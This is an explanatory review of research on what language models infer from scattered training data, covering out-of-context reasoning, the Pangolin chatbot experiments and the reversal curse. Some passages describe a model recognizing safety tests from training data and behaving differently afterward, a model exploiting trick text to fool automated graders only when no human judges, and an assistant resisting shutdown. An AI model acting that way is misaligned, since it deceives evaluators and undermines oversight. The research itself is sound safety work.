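# What language models infer from scattered training data: the limits researchers expected and what experiments found

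## Why next-token training was expected to limit what models infer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To write a reply, the software around the network draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares the possible continuations to a branching tree, in which each reply is one path.

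What the network has learned sits in its weights, the billions of numbers that fix how it turns input into output. Developers set the weights by training. They take a very large collection of documents, have the network predict each token from the tokens before it, and adjust the weights in small steps so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Write $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ for the tokens of a document from the collection $D$, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$. Next-token prediction means looking for weights that make this loss small:

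$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the training loss, while a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) reverse the sign, so that training maximizes the sum, and stress that during training the network always sees the actual preceding text and never its own guesses. Each term in the sum scores the prediction of one token using only the earlier text of the same document. The target is the token the writer put next, whether or not what they wrote is true.

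Developers first run this procedure on a huge, general collection of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of the resulting model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as sample dialogues that make it behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning is also convenient for experiments, because researchers can add facts they invented and know exactly which documents contain them.

### Reasoning outside the context window

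A model's context window is the text it can use while producing an answer. If a prompt includes several worked examples of a task, the model can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The model can also write out intermediate steps before the answer, called a chain of thought, which then become part of the context window. In both cases, a person can read the examples or steps that led to the answer.

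Owain Evans, who leads a research group on AI safety, uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases in which a model reaches a conclusion that requires real reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in the context window. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model allowed to write out its steps can state that Swift was born in 1989, recall that Camilo José Cela won that year, and then answer. A model told to answer immediately has to produce Cela's name without writing those steps. Its training text surely contains Swift's birth year and the list of laureates, but probably in different places. Evans concedes that one often cannot be sure a model has not memorized an answer, so he prefers questions that nobody is likely to have written down.

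An earlier talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2023), illustrated the contrast with a simple logical inference. When a prompt contained the premises "A implies B" and "A", GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could easily tell whether B was true. In the contrasting case, each premise appears in a separate training document and neither appears in the prompt. A model might still answer correctly by recalling both premises when asked and combining them inside the network. Or training might already have combined them, leaving only one stored fact to recall. Evans thought that with a hundred premises, recalling each in turn would be very unlikely to work, so only combination during training could explain a success.

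The same idea applies to induction. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) defines inductive out-of-context reasoning as inferring a hidden value from many indirect observations in the training data and then using it in new tasks. For example, a document that records a single flip of a biased coin gives almost no evidence about the bias. Evans has remarked that telling one degree of bias from another might take 50 or 100 flips, and that a person who saw one flip a day would probably fail.

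### The argument from separate documents

One reason to expect failure runs as follows.

1. Each term of the loss scores one token, given only the earlier tokens of the same document.
2. Two facts appear in different documents, and no document states what follows from them together.
3. So no term of the loss gets smaller when the network links the two facts.
4. Therefore training does not create the link, and the model can draw the conclusion only with the facts or the steps in its context window.

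The closest thing to a published version of this argument is *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, April 2023), which tries to explain why a chain of thought helps even though it adds no new data. Its explanation is that training text is local, meaning that a document covers a few closely related topics. Wikipedia's page on a country names the capital, and its page on the capital describes the climate, but the country page seldom gives the capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital should therefore do better if it first writes "Paris".

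They proved a result for a simple case. Take a chain of variables $Y_1, Y_2, \ldots, Y_N$, each depending only on the one before it, and suppose that the training samples only ever show neighboring pairs. To estimate $Y_3$ from $Y_1$, a model can answer directly, or it can go through the middle variable:

$$P(Y_3 \mid Y_1) = \sum_{b} P(Y_3 \mid Y_2 = b)\,P(Y_2 = b \mid Y_1)$$

The theorem concerns the probability distribution that minimizes the usual prediction loss plus a second term, which pulls every estimate toward uniform guessing. For neighboring pairs, the best distribution is a mixture of the truth and the uniform guess. For pairs that never appear together, the prediction loss does not penalize a wrong estimate, so the second term alone determines the direct answer, which is a uniform guess over all possible values. Going through the middle variable always gives a less biased estimate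 than the direct answer.

This supports the third step of the argument but not the fourth. The theorem minimizes over all possible distributions, so the estimate for an unseen pair can take any value without affecting the others. Without the second term, every estimate for the unseen pair does equally well, including the correct one. A neural network has less freedom because the same weights produce all its answers, so adjusting them for one document changes its output on others. The architecture and training procedure determine what a network does with a pair it never saw, because the loss does not.

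Experiments in the same paper support this. Prystawski and colleagues trained small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on samples from artificial networks of 100 variables and withheld certain pairs of variables throughout. Step-by-step estimates came very close to the truth after about 120 million tokens of training, while direct estimates improved quickly and then stalled. However, the direct estimates tended toward each value's overall frequency rather than the uniform guesses in the theorem, and the researchers say that their theory does not explain why. The direct estimates differed from those frequencies by a mean squared error of 0.115 when the samples grouped variables that really influenced each other, and by 0.029 when the groupings came from the wrong network. Training conditions that produced estimates further from the overall frequencies also produced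 estimates closer to the truth, so some information about the withheld pairs had probably reached the direct answers.

For induction, even the third step fails. Suppose thousands of documents each give one input and one output of an unnamed function. A network that has in effect worked out the function predicts each document better, so combining the documents lowers the loss. Naming the function in words doesn't lower it, because no training document does so. The doubt then becomes whether the network can use the pattern to answer a kind of question it never met in training.

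### The argument from imitation

A separate line of thought concerns what models can report about themselves.

1. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what people wrote.
2. What people wrote describes people, fictional machines and earlier AI systems, and not the network now in training.
3. A question to the model about itself is one more piece of text to continue.
4. Therefore the answer repeats what such text usually contains, and is no evidence about the model's own states or habits.

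In January 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander explained this view to a general audience in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Janus Simulators*, about the idea that GPT models simulate text. He describes a user who got a poor answer, then rewrote the prompt as a passage in which a very smart AI answers the question, and got a better one. Alexander's interpretation was that the model had been continuing a text about the question the first time too.

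Shanahan and colleagues made the case more fully that May. They describe a chatbot as playing a character, drawing on the novels, interviews and film scripts in its training data, and they apply the same description to its apparent self-awareness. Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, and then asks what it was. If the final reply is regenerated, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. The chatbot never chose an object at the start, even though its reply reads like a report of that choice.

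Later that year, Perez and Long (2023) argued in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that, given the training data and objectives, a model's statements such as "I am in pain" are unlikely to rest on introspection, meaning an assessment of its own internal states. The data contain human reports of pain and papers on AI consciousness. Fine-tuning on human ratings also distorts such statements, since raters may favor or punish them. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) write that people presume by default that a model's answers about its own suffering or unmet needs are artifacts of its training data.

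Here too the conclusion goes further than the premises, which establish only what training rewards. A network may come to contain much more than that. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), by the philosopher David Chalmers, draws a parallel with evolution. Natural selection favors only reproductive fitness, yet it produced sight and flight because they improved fitness. Pressure to predict text might likewise lead a network to develop a model of the world that the text describes. That model might not include the network itself, and Chalmers lists self-models among the things still to be built.

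In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) proposed ways in which self-knowledge could improve prediction even under the pure prediction loss. Suppose the training data include a paper describing how those data were assembled, with a rule that removes any document sharing 2,000 tokens with another. If the current document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, its next token must differ from the earlier document's, and a model that applied the paper to its own situation could predict this. Training data also contain text from other language models, which a model might predict better by drawing on its own tendencies. Berglund and colleagues call these ideas speculative and add that a model might first learn to make the same predictions from many examples, in which case self-knowledge would not improve them. They also note that fine-tuning on human feedback does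 reward accurate statements about the model, so the first premise holds only for pretraining.

The imitation view also leaves open how shallow the imitation is. Grosse and colleagues note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) that role-play could involve anything from stitching together surface phrases to much richer mechanisms. They estimated which training passages had most affected particular outputs of an early AI assistant that talked like a rogue machine, and the results favored imitation of examples and descriptions in the data. But in one case, the assistant's resistance to being shut down seemed to derive from a passage about a person's survival instinct.

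### The strong claim and the weak claim

Both arguments can support a strong claim or a weak one, and writers do not always make clear which they mean. The strong claim is that a model trained on next-token prediction cannot join scattered facts without writing out the steps, or cannot describe itself except by repeating its training text. The weak claim is that current models, trained in the usual way, mostly do not do these things. One well-controlled success refutes the strong claim. The weak claim can be true of one generation of models and false of the next.

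Proving the strong claim from the loss alone would require showing that no weights with a low loss contain the ability, and neither argument attempts this. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the underlying mistake the "Redescription Fallacy", which is concluding that a system lacks some capacity because its workings can be described in deflating terms, such as "merely" predicting the next token. They hold that many of these disputes can be settled only with evidence from trained models.

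Reasoning from the objective did, however, lead Bachmann and Nagarajan to a real limit. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over text can be represented by some next-token predictor, but they argued that training may not find it. They tested this on a graph with several arms running out from a center, where the task was to write the path from the center to a given endpoint. During training the network sees the correct path so far, and after the first step only one edge leads onward, so it can look up each next node without planning. That shortcut leaves very little training signal for the first step, which is the only hard one. Both architectures they tried failed completely, although the task is easy, and training on several future tokens at once fixed the failure in some settings. Their argument was convincing because they identified a specific mechanism and ran an experiment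 that could have contradicted it.

### Who expected a limit

The evidence that researchers expected these limits comes more from reported surprise than from published forecasts. The most direct testimony is from Evans, in the 2024 interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. Before the work on *Connecting the Dots*, he had informally asked various alignment researchers whether models could do this kind of reasoning, and he reported that "for most of the results in the paper, they said no." Most of the results surprised him too. He did not give names, numbers or the wording of his questions, and he said he would like harder evidence. His poll shows that people close to the subject expected these limits, but not how many did, or whether they meant that models could not do this reasoning or would not. Better evidence on this kind of forecasting came later, from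 a survey that researchers took before the results on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior produces broad harm.

Berglund and colleagues wrote in September 2023 that models passed their test of out-of-context reasoning "to our surprise". The same paper proposes how self-knowledge might arise in pretraining, so they did not hold the strong claim. Treutlein and colleagues also called the abilities they found surprising. In the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one later reviewer wrote, "I would not have predicted this", but added that the result had come to seem natural. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, found it unsurprising once he had thought it through. He argued that a model can already represent a function such as x − 176, so thousands of small weight updates need only tie a new name to that representation. Both comments came after the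 result was known, and reports of surprise are also biased because people who had expected success had less reason to mention it.

The statements that predate the relevant experiments are hedged. Prystawski and colleagues wrote that a model might answer the question about France's capital directly but would likely do better with the intermediate step. Perez and Long denied that genuine self-reports are impossible in principle, and suspected that existing training had already produced the beginnings of the ability. The unhedged claim was more a general attitude than a specific prediction. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) describes the idea that LLMs only predict the next token as a popular view among AI modelers, but that idea is too general to show which tests a model will fail.

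In a December 2023 talk, Evans reported that larger models had improved less than his group expected at combining premises from separate training documents, though he called it partly an open question whether models could do this. He said the answer mattered for safety because a model that gets better at this with scale might work out facts that its developers had deliberately removed from the training data, including how they intend to test it. If the ability stays weak, models gain no new knowledge without explicit verbal reasoning, so people can watch for dangerous plans by reading what the models write.

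## Following a description without seeing an example: the 2023 chatbot experiment

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues asked whether a model could pass a test that it had only read about. Developers test models for safety before releasing them, and papers and code describing those tests end up online, where later models' training data come from. A model that recognized such a test and remembered how it worked could behave well during the test and differently afterward. This would require what the researchers call situational awareness, which means knowing that it is a model and whether it is being tested or in real use. They thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had very little situational awareness, so they studied one component of it, the ability to behave in a way that fits a description in the training data.

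This is a step from declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) to procedural knowledge (knowing how to do it). A German speaker who reads that a colleague answers every letter in German can imitate the colleague at once. It is less obvious that a model trained to predict text can take this step. If a model is trained on an English sentence stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, the training directly rewards it only for predicting that sentence, not for replying "Es ist sonnig" when someone asks Pangolin about the weather.

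The researchers invented seven chatbots, gave each one a task, and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them. In a typical test prompt, the model read that Pangolin, one of the chatbots, "is given the input" followed by a question, and then had to write Pangolin's reply. The prompt included no instructions or examples of the task, and the researchers wanted the answer without a chain of thought. They asked 100 questions per chatbot, marked each answer right or wrong, and averaged the scores over the seven chatbots.

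### Repeated and reworded descriptions

They began with the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on data containing 300 identical copies of each one-sentence description, making up to five passes through the data. The best run scored 6%, compared with 2% for GPT-3 before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. Evans, who managed the project, called this stage "a complete failure" in his December 2023 talk.

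The researchers then changed the data in two ways. First, they had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, because a fact in ordinary pretraining text appears many times in different words. One version read "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked by hand that no paraphrase contained an example of the behavior. Second, they added three more chatbots with 50 sample dialogues each, so that the model could learn that a chatbot's description helps to predict its replies. The seven test chatbots still had no sample dialogues.

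Paraphrases alone raised accuracy to 17%. Sample dialogues without paraphrases left it at about 0%, below the untrained model's 2%. With full paraphrasing and sample dialogues together, accuracy reached 37%. The researchers also kept the size of the dataset fixed and varied the share that was paraphrased instead of repeated. Paraphrasing 10% was enough for the model to score clearly above the untrained baseline.

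In the first run, the model processed each description at least 300 times and still did not act on it. The same model, with the same training objective and the same facts, succeeded once the wording varied. The first failure therefore came from how the researchers had presented the facts, not from a fixed limit of next-token prediction, although at the time it seemed to confirm the argument from separate documents. The failed setup was also the less realistic one for well-known facts, which training data seldom repeat hundreds of times in identical words. A negative result like this supports a forecast about models trained in the same way, but a broader forecast needs evidence that models still fail after reasonable changes to the training data. Some failures do persist after such changes, including the failure on reversed facts.

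Berglund and colleagues did not establish why paraphrasing helps. In his talk, Evans suggested that a model does not really absorb a fact unless it appears in the training data in more than one order, as it does when paraphrased. When a reader asked online whether the benefit came from variety or from a few useful paraphrases, the researchers replied that they had not tested this. They guessed, without much confidence, that repeating the best 20 or so would work better than using all 300.

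Later work made paraphrasing a standard tool for teaching models new facts. According to *PASTA* (2026), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li separately found that varied paraphrases help models integrate new knowledge. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), a model rephrased each training sentence and wrote out inferences linking each document to the rest of the dataset. In *KItCAT* (2026), Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues at IBM looked for a substitute that needs fewer resources, because manuals and other niche documents seldom repeat a fact. They replaced random tokens in the training input but left the tokens to be predicted unchanged, so that one document yielded many different inputs. This consistently improved on ordinary further training. The difficulty seen in the 2023 experiment remains for facts that are seldom repeated.

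### Differences between tasks and model sizes

The 37% average combines tasks with very different accuracies. The table gives accuracies after training on both paraphrases and sample dialogues, for two sizes of GPT-3 and two sizes of LLaMA-1, a model family from Meta.

| Chatbot | Described behavior | GPT-3, 0.4 billion weights | GPT-3, 175 billion | LLaMA-1, 7 billion | LLaMA-1, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
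| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 0% | 70% | 51% | 31% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Kakapo | Extracts the name from a text | 0% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Gives the sentiment of a text | 10% | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Quokka | Always says it is helpful, harmless and honest | 60% | 100% | 76% | 98% |
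| Average | | 10% | 37% | 22% | 23% |

Pangolin, the example the researchers used to explain the experiment, scored zero at every size of GPT-3 with this prompt. The largest GPT-3 averaged between 5% and 42%, depending on which of seven prompt formats the researchers used. With one of those formats, GPT-3 models did answer mostly in German in a harder version of the test that required combining information from two documents.

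Berglund and colleagues report that accuracy rose with model size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. The trend is clear for GPT-3, whose averages were 10%, 14%, 29% and 37% from the smallest model to the largest. The LLaMA-1 averages differ by only one point, which is weak evidence of a trend. One reader objected that the small models did well only on Quokka's fixed phrase, which requires little more than word association. The researchers replied that the second-smallest GPT-3 model had also beaten the smallest on a different set of tasks without the phrase.

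Larger models improve partly because they do these tasks better even when the description is in the prompt. After roughly allowing for this, Evans saw little improvement with size in the out-of-context part, although he thought it was hard to measure. The small models were much worse at acting on a description, but not because they couldn't remember it. Even the smallest could learn to recall it about as well as the largest when asked in an unfamiliar way what the chatbot does.

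Another researcher, whom Evans and others advised, reran the experiment and questioned whether the models had answered without intermediate steps. The original grading accepted replies such as "The calling code is +61", which state the task before giving the answer. Accepting only bare answers lowered the average score from 34% to 17%. Adding a few examples of bare answers to the prompt raised it back to about the earlier level, so the model could apparently do the task in one step but did not use the required format without examples. More inventive paraphrases, including poems and mock reports, raised the German score from 0% to 20%.

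The same researcher invented six new tasks that were unlikely to appear in pretraining data, and the largest model improved on only two of them. In the original experiment, GPT-3 could already write German and give antonyms, so the descriptions only had to connect a new name to an existing skill. Berglund and colleagues acknowledged that learning an unfamiliar skill from a description is harder.

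These scores are now of historical interest. In his 2026 primer, Evans lists the paper among early studies of weaker models and recommends it mainly for its concepts and experimental design.

### How a description changes later training

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether a description could affect what a model learns afterward. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They asked the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-1 how Pangolin would respond to requests for one-sentence movie reviews. The prompt did not mention German. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a review in German earned another 10.

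Models trained earlier on Pangolin's description found the bonus quickly. After 500 training steps, they replied in German 88% of the time, and their average reward reached 9.16. Models trained on the same data without that description never found the bonus, and their reward leveled off at about 0.94. The researchers ran each condition 50 times. The description only had to produce occasional German replies, because the reward then made them common.

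Evans described a preliminary version that is closer to the safety concern. His group fine-tuned a Llama model on statements that automated graders give high scores to a certain kind of trick text. When asked for a movie review that an automated grader would score, the model used the trick 4% of the time, while a model not trained on those statements never did. After reinforcement learning, the model usually used the trick. When told that a human would judge the review, the model did not use it.

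### Reliable and unreliable sources

In the main experiment, all the descriptions were true, but real training data contain errors and contradictions. Berglund and colleagues therefore wrote two conflicting descriptions for each of 60 chatbots and attributed one to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed statements that agreed with one of the two sources. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

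The model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when the unattributed statements had always agreed with TechNews, 100% when they had agreed in 90% of cases, 92% when they had agreed in 75%, and 60% when they favored neither source. The model only had to state the task in this test. Early attempts to make it act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

A stricter test came from the group that, according to Evans, first used the term "out-of-context" for this kind of learning. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) took questions and answers about famous people and replaced every name with a random alias. Separate documents, called definitions, linked each alias to a name, and each began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. Definitions with one tag always fitted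 the answers, and those with the other never did. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-weight model on all this, then trained it further on definitions of new aliases, without any questions.

The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the difference must have come from the first round of training. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. Training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them equally well and differed only in how much it used them to answer questions. This is further evidence against the argument from separate documents, because nothing in the second round rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

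The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. It weakened as the researchers averaged more documents into each weight update, although general performance also fell. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that, after the first round of training, learning a reliably tagged definition changes the weights in much the same direction as learning the matching answers would. Their measurements were consistent with this, but they could not say why it happens. They also could not explain why the model, when asked directly whom an alias stood for, did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one.

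### Descriptions that conflict with examples

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, studied what happens when a description conflicts with the examples. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on dialogues in which an assistant refuses every question about a medical problem with a body part. They added statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts that never appeared in the dialogues.

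Meinke and Evans measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of answering and the probability of refusing. The statements raised the log odds by 0.58 on average. This shift would bring a 1% chance of an answer to slightly under 2%, although Meinke and Evans give the figure as 3%.

A second task compared model sizes. The training examples were short profiles of teachers, 80% of them men in European countries and 80% women in African countries, or the reverse. Other statements contradicted this pattern for countries that had no profiles, such as a statement that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. These statements shifted the log odds by 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 and 0.52 in the largest, and by 1.46 in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and 0.99 in the 13-billion-weight version. If the profiles imply a 20% probability that an Italian teacher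 is a woman, a shift of 0.52 raises it to about 30% and a shift of 1.46 to about 52%. A model that followed the statements completely would give about 90%.

Keyword matching did not fully explain the effect, which was weaker but persisted when the statements said "women" and the profiles said "female", and when the researchers asked about a country's capital instead of the country. Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, but found no strong evidence that they did. They saw no current cause for concern but recommended continued monitoring. Their results also matter for interpreting the chatbot scores, because Pangolin's description had no examples to compete with.

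### From behavior back to the description

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the direction of the inference. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as rain from a wet lawn. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies showed one of these behaviors, and asked it what its name was and how it behaves.

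GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, compared with 49% of the time with no replies to go on. The method failed for the other two chatbots, and replies full of words starting with vowels made GPT-4o less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. Imran and colleagues note that GPT-4o might have reasoned from the replies to the behavior and then to the name, or that training might simply have linked the name and the behavior closely enough for one to bring up the other, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

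They also trained GPT-4o to behave like Axolotl over seven rounds, using replies with a steadily higher share of words beginning with a vowel. A model first trained on the descriptions reached a 50% share after four rounds, while a model without that training took all seven. The first model also began to call itself Axolotl more often, but the rate peaked after the second round and later fell below its starting level. Imran and colleagues could not determine whether this was evidence against abduction or whether the model was forgetting the descriptions as training continued.

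## Reversed facts and ignored negations: failures that did occur

While working on the chatbot experiment, two members of the team, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, found that a model that had learned a fact in one order could not use it in the other, and that better paraphrasing did not fix this. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described the problem that September. After training on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", a model may correctly answer who Tereshkova was, but when asked who the first woman in space was, it does no better than if it had never been trained on the sentence.

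### Training in one order and asking in the other

The researchers needed facts that were absent from pretraining data, so they had GPT-4 invent people and give each one a unique description. Daphne Barrington, for example, directed "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first. They wrote another 30 in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts often appear in either order. They paraphrased each fact 30 times per order, keeping the order fixed. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the whole set and then tested it on the first two groups with new wordings.

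For facts trained with the description first, the largest GPT-3 gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, it gave the correct description 50.0% of the time and, in reverse, the correct name 0.0% of the time. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the researchers required an exact match, which is harder with a description than with a name.

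A model can learn something about a fact and still answer wrongly, so the researchers also gave it a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the dataset. In 12 training runs, covering four sizes of GPT-3, they found no significant difference. In 11 of the 12, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

The researchers then tried to eliminate the failure by varying the training settings, switching to Llama-1 and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents, but none of these changes worked. They also replaced the facts with instructions on how to answer certain questions. Llama-1 models scored above 80% when the instruction gave the question before the answer, and below 7% when it gave the answer first. The contrast with the chatbot experiment, where paraphrasing had enabled the models to succeed, fits Evans's guess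 that a model needs to see a fact in more than one order.

In a test on real people, GPT-4 was asked to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Because the pairs came from GPT-4's own answers, it had learned each fact in one direction. But when it was given the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

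This second test is weaker evidence than the first, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training data contained and suspected that OpenAI had trained it to withhold information about individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming parents than children, which makes it less likely that withholding explains the result.

### Two parallel discoveries

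Fine-tuning might still have been to blame, since it adds a few facts to a model that has already been trained. In *Physics of Language Models*, published a few days later, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They also trained the models on the reverse task, identifying a person from these details, for half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

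Accuracy was close to zero, even when the model was given all six details and had to produce only a first name. Datasets 50 times larger and models 5.5 times larger did not help. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some of the details before the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Few people could do the second task either, so the biographies are the better test. But GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. Online copies of the Bible print numbers both before and after each verse, so the training data contained every step in the order GPT-4 used.

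The third group had found the effect a month earlier, and Evans's 2026 primer credits them as co-discoverers. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues applied their estimates of each passage's influence to invented facts, such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Passages that mentioned the presidency before the name strongly influenced the model's ability to complete that sentence. Passages with the name first had much less influence, and deleting the presidency from them made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Similarly, putting the Mandarin before the English cut a passage's influence on English-to-Mandarin translation at least tenfold. The method approximates small changes around a finished model's weights, and Grosse and colleagues warned that it could miss things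 a model learns over a full course of training. The biographies experiment covered full training and found the same failure.

### Why the reverse direction stays untouched

Call the name A and the description B. When a document consists of the sentence "A is B", training raises this quantity:

$$\log p_\theta(\text{A is B}) = \log p_\theta(\text{A}) + \log p_\theta(\text{is} \mid \text{A}) + \log p_\theta(\text{B} \mid \text{A is})$$

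The first term makes A more likely at the start of a document, and the last term makes B more likely after A. The answer to a reversed question depends on $p_\theta(\text{A} \mid \text{B is})$, which is not in the sum because the network never has to predict A after B.

A model can consistently assign a high probability to "A is B" and a low probability to "B is A", because they are different strings. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this, even though it implies that if A makes B more likely, B also makes A more likely. The two sentences are connected because people who state a fact in one order often state it in the other, so a good learner would treat the first sentence as evidence that the second will appear. Berglund and colleagues therefore describe the reversal curse mainly as a failure to learn this pattern in human writing.

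The missing term does not fully explain the failure, because the two orders share weights, and training on one could still have helped with the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest a reason it does not. Training on "A is B" may change the network's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to also add information about A to the representation of B, but the update depends only on predicting B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B. Grosse and colleagues offer a similar account based on layers, the successive stages of computation in a network. In their account, the lower layers process the words already read, and the top layers work out the details of the words to come. Training on "A is B" therefore changes how the lower layers process A and how the upper layers produce B, but the reversed question requires the lower layers to process B and the upper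 layers to produce A. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

Models can reverse a fact when it is in the context window. Berglund and colleagues put each fact in the prompt, after three worked examples, and asked for it in reverse. Across four sizes of GPT-3 and both directions, accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight tests and 96.67% in the other. The network doesn't need a stored link from B to A, because it can find B in the prompt and copy the name next to it. Ordinary training also rewards this skill. For example, a writer may state that Tereshkova was the first woman in space and later begin a sentence with "As the first woman in space". A network that can reverse the earlier statement will predict her name better.

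### A missing inference or a one-way memory

Allen-Zhu and Li drew the broadest conclusion, that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", and they blamed left-to-right training. On this reading, the reversal curse shows that the models lack very basic reasoning.

The near-perfect scores in context are hard to reconcile with that. They suggest that models can make the inference but store facts in a form that works in only one direction. Human recall also depends somewhat on direction, since people recite the alphabet more slowly backward than forward, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case as stark as theirs. In the online discussion *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a commenter noted that training a model to predict earlier words from later ones is equally valid. According to a later addition to the discussion, models trained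 in both directions and left-to-right models also trained on reversed text show the curse much less.

Reversal is not always a valid inference. "Rex is a dog" does not imply that a dog is Rex, so a model that swapped the two ends of every sentence would make mistakes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task by the relation. If A stands in relation $R$ to B, then B stands in the inverse relation $R^{-1}$ to A, as "husband of" becomes "wife of". Reversal is valid for the invented celebrities because each description fits only one person.

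One-way memory is the better explanation, but the failure still counts as a failure. A model that can reverse a sentence in its prompt but not the same sentence from its training data lacks out-of-context reasoning for that fact, even if its reasoning is otherwise sound.

### When reversal succeeds

Later work found several ways to avoid the reversal curse. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from 2025, trained models on statements of simple relations such as equality, changing only the numbers that represent newly added tokens. The models mostly, though not consistently, did better than chance on questions that relied on symmetry and similar properties. Models fine-tuned only on examples of numerical functions going from input to output have also inverted those functions.

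In February 2026, Ma, Huang and colleagues reported in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that a left-to-right model with a billion weights reached a 50% success rate on reversed facts. The same model scored near zero when fine-tuned on the forward facts alone. The improvement came from a change in the training data, and they proved that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the reversal curse with the same training recipe. This contradicts the view that left-to-right prediction makes reversal impossible.

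A model that answers reversed questions correctly may not have formed one general idea of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that learn by filling in hidden words, with text available on both sides of the gap. These models answered reversed questions only if training had at some point hidden the first entity and made the model predict it. The researchers found little sign inside the networks of a single record that served both directions, and the forward and reverse versions looked more like two separate entries. In those models, then, the remedy worked by training the second direction too, which is consistent with the argument from the objective.

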